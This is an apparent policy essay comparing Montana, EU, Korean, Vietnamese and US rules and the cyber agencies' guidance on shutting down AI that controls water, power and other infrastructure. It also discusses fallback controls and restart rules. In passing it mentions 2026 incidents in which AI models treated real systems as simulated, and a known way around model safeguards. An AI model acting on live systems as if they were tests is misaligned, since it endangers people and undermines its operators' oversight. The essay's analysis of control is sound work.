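The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly restricts regulation. State and local governments may limit the private use of computers for lawful purposes only where this is necessary for a compelling public interest. Even so, the bill that Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced, Senate Bill 212, included a firm rule for critical infrastructure such as power plants and water systems. If AI controlled all or part of a facility, the deployer (the organization using the AI) would have had to:

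- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time";
- consider any disruption to the infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown;
- review each year, and test, a policy that included a fallback for running the facility without the AI.

The Montana Legislature amended the bill to replace all three duties with a different one. The deployer must now develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognized framework for managing AI risks. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts.

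Suppose an AI system at a Montana water utility starts to empty a storage tank. The original bill would have required the utility to already have a tested fallback and a way to take back control of the pumps. The act requires only a policy, which the utility may write after the AI has started work, and sets no deadline for it.

The version the Montana Legislature enacted also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a phrase it does not define. The utility could argue that setting a pump's speed is a "narrow procedural task", which is exempt. Technology that answers questions or makes recommendations in natural language is also exempt if it has an acceptable use policy against unlawful content. An AI assistant that advises grid operators in an emergency might therefore be exempt.

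The policy may still do some good. One of the frameworks the act names, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes mechanisms for disengaging or deactivating an AI system, Perez notes. A utility that followed this framework closely would restore part of what the legislature removed, but the act only requires utilities to consider it.

The amendment could also make a later shutdown rule harder to defend. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control as an example of a compelling public interest. The act lists a risk management policy instead. The list is not exhaustive, so a county or state agency could still argue that a shutdown rule was justified, but it would have to make that case itself.

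MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an article by a firm that tracks state legislation, gives no specific reason for the amendment. It quotes Zolnikov's general view that most states are "going in the wrong direction because of fear-mongering" and that regulation is unfair to business. This explains why Zolnikov wanted the act, but not why the shutdown clause in Zolnikov's own bill was removed.

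No other state appears to have adopted a similar clause. Arizona passed a narrower law in the same month, which only stops local governments from restricting computing at people's homes. California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Perez found that state AI laws require reports, assessments or disclosures, and none gives anyone the power to halt a running system. This finding is good but not conclusive evidence, because Perez's survey omits Montana's act and is probably incomplete.

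### The European stop button

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). A safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property. An AI system that only adjusts pumps to save electricity may fall outside the category, unless its mistakes could cause such harm.

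Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the person overseeing it can intervene in its operation or interrupt it. A stop button or similar procedure must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

Article 26(5) requires deployers to suspend use of the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the provider's instructions. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the rules.

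The deployer does not need proof of danger before it suspends the system, which helps when readings are unreliable or someone suspects tampering. The weakness is that the deployer makes this decision itself, even though it may lose money by stopping and depends on the provider for much of what it knows about the AI.

The EU AI Act does not define a safe state. Article 14 also refers to the state of the AI system, which may differ from the state of the facility. When an AI halts and stops sending commands, the pumps it switched off an hour earlier may still be off. For a water utility, a useful definition would cover the tank and pumps as well as the software.

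Suspending a safety component can also remove protection. If an AI system closes a valve when the pressure in a gas network gets too high, switching the AI off leaves the network unprotected unless something else does the same job. The AI Act lists backup and fail-safe plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. The stricter standard for safety systems in process plants requires a plant to compensate for lost protection or go to a safe state.

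Regulators can intervene, but only slowly. An authority that finds a risk can require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and may give it up to 15 working days to do so. Providers have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. Perez points out that no public authority can use the stop button itself, and that nobody is required to confirm that the system has stopped.

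Responsibility can also move to a company with less control. If a utility substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes over the provider's duties, although the original provider may still run the model on its own servers. The original provider must then give the utility information and reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the utility can show the system meets the Act's requirements. A utility in this position should specify in its contract who will stop the model in an emergency.

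The stop-button duty and the duty to suspend do not apply yet. The EU postponed both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists critical infrastructure among the uses whose deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, is 2 August 2028.

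The delay is meant to give a standards committee time to work out how providers can comply. Providers that follow the published standards will be presumed to have met their obligations, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The European Commission had wanted to link the start date to the standards. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

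### Advice from the cyber agencies

The joint guidance of December 2025 is clearer about what should take over from the AI. In it, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners recommend that every process using AI have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for this switch in advance, such as a minimum safe level of AI performance, and add the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and emergency procedures.

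The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision. They do so partly because problems can escalate before operators notice them, and partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. A person would usually be even slower, so a conventional controller is the sensible choice for such equipment.

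The agencies are blunter about language models, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they can produce plausible but false information. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models treated real computer systems as simulated suggest that this advice is still sound, although the guidance is now a year old and models have become much more capable.

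The agencies do not say exactly what counts as a safety decision. A model that closes a valve clearly makes one, but if it only recommends closing the valve, the decision stays with a person, who may have little time to check the advice. The agencies suggest training staff to test an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses, which would help only if staff have time to do it.

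Some of the advice covers buying equipment, because suppliers increasingly build AI into their products. The agencies suggest that buyers demand control over when AI features are on, and ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud. A utility can get these terms most easily before it signs the contract.

Every action under the guidance is voluntary, as its disclaimer states. The guidance could still gain some force indirectly, for example if a utility wrote it into a supplier's contract or a Montana deployer drew on it for the risk management policy. The agencies note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so their own advice may be more useful to a plant than a general AI framework.

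### Five questions about a stop

The table compares the three sets of rules, with separate columns for the two versions of Montana's law.

| Question | Montana's original bill | Montana's act | EU AI Act | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the AI? | The deployer | No rule | The person overseeing it; the deployer must suspend use if it suspects a risk | The operator, or an automatic threshold |
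| On what evidence? | No rule | No rule | Reason to think the system may present a risk | Results below the operator's safety or performance thresholds |
| How fast? | In a "reasonable amount of time" | No rule | No time limit for the stop | No time limit |
| Into what state? | Human control, with a fallback to keep the facility running | No rule | "A safe state", undefined | Conventional automation or manual control |
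| Who may restart it? | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

No single time limit would suit every facility. The town's water tank in the earlier example took five hours to empty, while some liquid-cooled servers slowed down after 23 seconds without their pumps. A rule could require each operator to calculate how long it would have before harm occurs and show in a test that people can regain control sooner. A water utility whose crew needed 40 minutes to take over the pumps would pass easily. A data centre with those servers could not rely on people to take over in time, so it would have to install automatic protection.

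The lack of a restart rule is a more serious gap. The people who want to restart a plant are often losing money while it is stopped, and they may not know why the AI failed. At a minimum, a rule could require them to identify the cause, test the correction away from the live equipment, and get approval from someone who is not responsible for production.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how a conditional restart can work. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Access returned in stages over the next three weeks, after Anthropic trained a filter to block a known way around the models' safeguards. Perez observes that laws on stopping AI include almost no provisions for this kind of staged return.

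### How closely people should supervise

A stop button is designed for an AI system that acts on its own while a person watches. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four levels of human oversight and suggest where each belongs in infrastructure.

| Level | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation; limits and fallbacks are built in | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds |
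| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Steady operation; predicting maintenance needs |
| Human in the loop | Approve each important action before it happens | Restoring or rearranging a service |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules for escalation | Disasters and unexpected crises |

One facility may need several levels of human control at once. A grid operator could let software stabilize the voltage by itself, require a dispatcher's approval before it re-energizes a district, and leave managers to decide which hospitals get power first.

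This scheme allows more autonomy than the cyber agencies' advice does. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are too slow, provided that the design and its safeguards ensure safety. They are right that people are too slow for some tasks, but those tasks do not necessarily need AI. Conventional relays on power lines, for example, react fast enough without it.

The approval level has a weakness too. If a dispatcher must approve each of 200 switching steps to restore a district, they may soon be clicking without checking. Approving the whole sequence in advance, with planned pauses, would leave more time to think. Sharma and Pursiainen recognize that a crisis impairs both human judgement and AI, and they recommend exercises and simulator training. Their scheme draws on earlier research and standards, not on trials of the four levels, so it is more useful for planning than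 as proof of what works.

### Stopping powers in other countries

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Most of these concern a service or a licence, and just three provide for halting a running AI system: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build in a shutdown function, so a company could receive a binding request and have no quick way to carry it out. Perez also doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in an emergency.

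Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also order a suspension. But these measures apply only after an incident, and a facility's operator needs to act earlier, for example when a tank is draining but not yet empty.

The American AI Kill Switch Act, still a bill, would require developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. After an incident of a kind defined in the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company operating the AI to restrict it or shut it down. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. The bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

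Even a prompt order may reach only part of an AI agent, because different companies may control its model, software, servers, computer chips and electricity. None of the laws Perez surveyed covers the servers, chips or power supply. Perez proposes that an agency be able to give emergency orders to the companies that provide them, and that everyone needed to stop an agent agree on a plan before it starts work. Each order would expire unless renewed, and would state who may certify that the agent can restart.

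These powers would be most useful against an agent spread across several companies' computers. A water utility with a switch beside its pumps could protect its supply without waiting for any of those companies.

### A control that anyone present can use

Perez's most practical proposal for a facility would require suppliers of equipment controlled by an AI agent to fit a clearly marked manual control that starts a safe stop. Anyone present could use it without a password or technical knowledge, and it would work independently of the agent.

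This would address the problem in Perez's incident data, where most cases of physical harm with no available stop involved missing technology rather than missing legal authority. It also puts the duty on the company best able to fulfil it. A pump manufacturer can add a hand switch cheaply during design, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has connected it to a pump.

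The proposal appears to conflict with the rules for refineries, which let any worker recommend a shutdown but allow only a qualified operator to order one. The conflict is smaller if the control only starts a safe stop. In a chemical plant, a button could disconnect the AI and hand the equipment to a simpler controller that would keep the cooling on. A qualified operator would then decide whether to shut down the process. On a kitchen oven, the button could turn off the heat.

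Giving everyone access to the stop button makes false stops more likely. Railways let passengers use emergency alarms but can fine those who use them without reasonable cause. A plant can also keep the public out of its control areas. The harm from a false stop depends on the fallback controller, so the supplier needs to test that controller as thoroughly as the button.

A local control can stop a pump, but it cannot help with every hazard. For example, it cannot cancel an order for chemicals that the agent placed an hour earlier. It also does not help at an unstaffed site, because someone would have to drive there to use it.

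### Keeping the service running without AI

Perez also thinks hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when their AI is interrupted. A water utility, for instance, might have to keep water flowing, but not as efficiently as usual. Perez finds no such duty in existing continuity rules or AI laws. Montana's original bill came close by requiring a plan for continuing operations without the AI.

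This duty matters even if the AI works perfectly. In the June 2026 dispute, a utility that relied on one of the withdrawn models would have lost it for up to three weeks because of a decision unrelated to its pumps, and would have needed another way to run them.

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in December 2026, argue for acting before such dependence becomes hard to reverse. They recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and other organizations manage AI in infrastructure using established practices for handling the risks of new technology. In their view, the current boom in AI investment can pay to make systems more resilient, but the opportunity will not last.

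The timing argument is persuasive for physical controls, because adding a manual valve to a drawing costs much less than digging up a pipe to fit one later. The argument is weaker for detailed software rules, which may be out of date within a year.

Pendleton and colleagues also stress that infrastructure uses AI and AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid company could therefore create the same kind of circular dependency that delayed Facebook's engineers. If it used a cloud-based AI to plan the restoration of power, and the blackout cut off the data centre or the link to it, the company would lose the AI when it most needed it. A tested plan on paper would let the company restore power without depending on the AI.

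### The case against detailed mandates

Critics of regulation object to its cost and rigidity. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments delayed the requirements without fixing the problem. The delay gives this view some support, because lawmakers had adopted the requirements before standards-writers settled how companies should meet them. Companies therefore had to prepare for a deadline without knowing what would be enough to comply.

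Requiring a particular device can also make a facility less safe. A button that cuts all power suits an escalator but not a chemical plant. A rule requiring human approval for every AI action would be just as unsuitable for equipment that can fail in seconds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has faced the same difficulty and now accepts alternatives to independent manual controls if a design is comparably safe.

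These objections are weaker against Montana's original clause, which had three short paragraphs, named no technology and let each deployer choose its own fallback. If anything, the clause was too vague, because an operator could not know whether 40 minutes was a "reasonable amount of time" for its own plant.

Its main cost would have been maintaining a working fallback. A small water utility might need only a hand switch, a float switch and a day of testing each year. A large grid company might have to keep dozens of field workers it would otherwise no longer need because of its AI. Lawmakers could limit the burden by applying the duty only where a loss of control could soon hurt people, and by accepting drills operators already hold for storms or cyberattacks, as long as staff switch off the AI during them.
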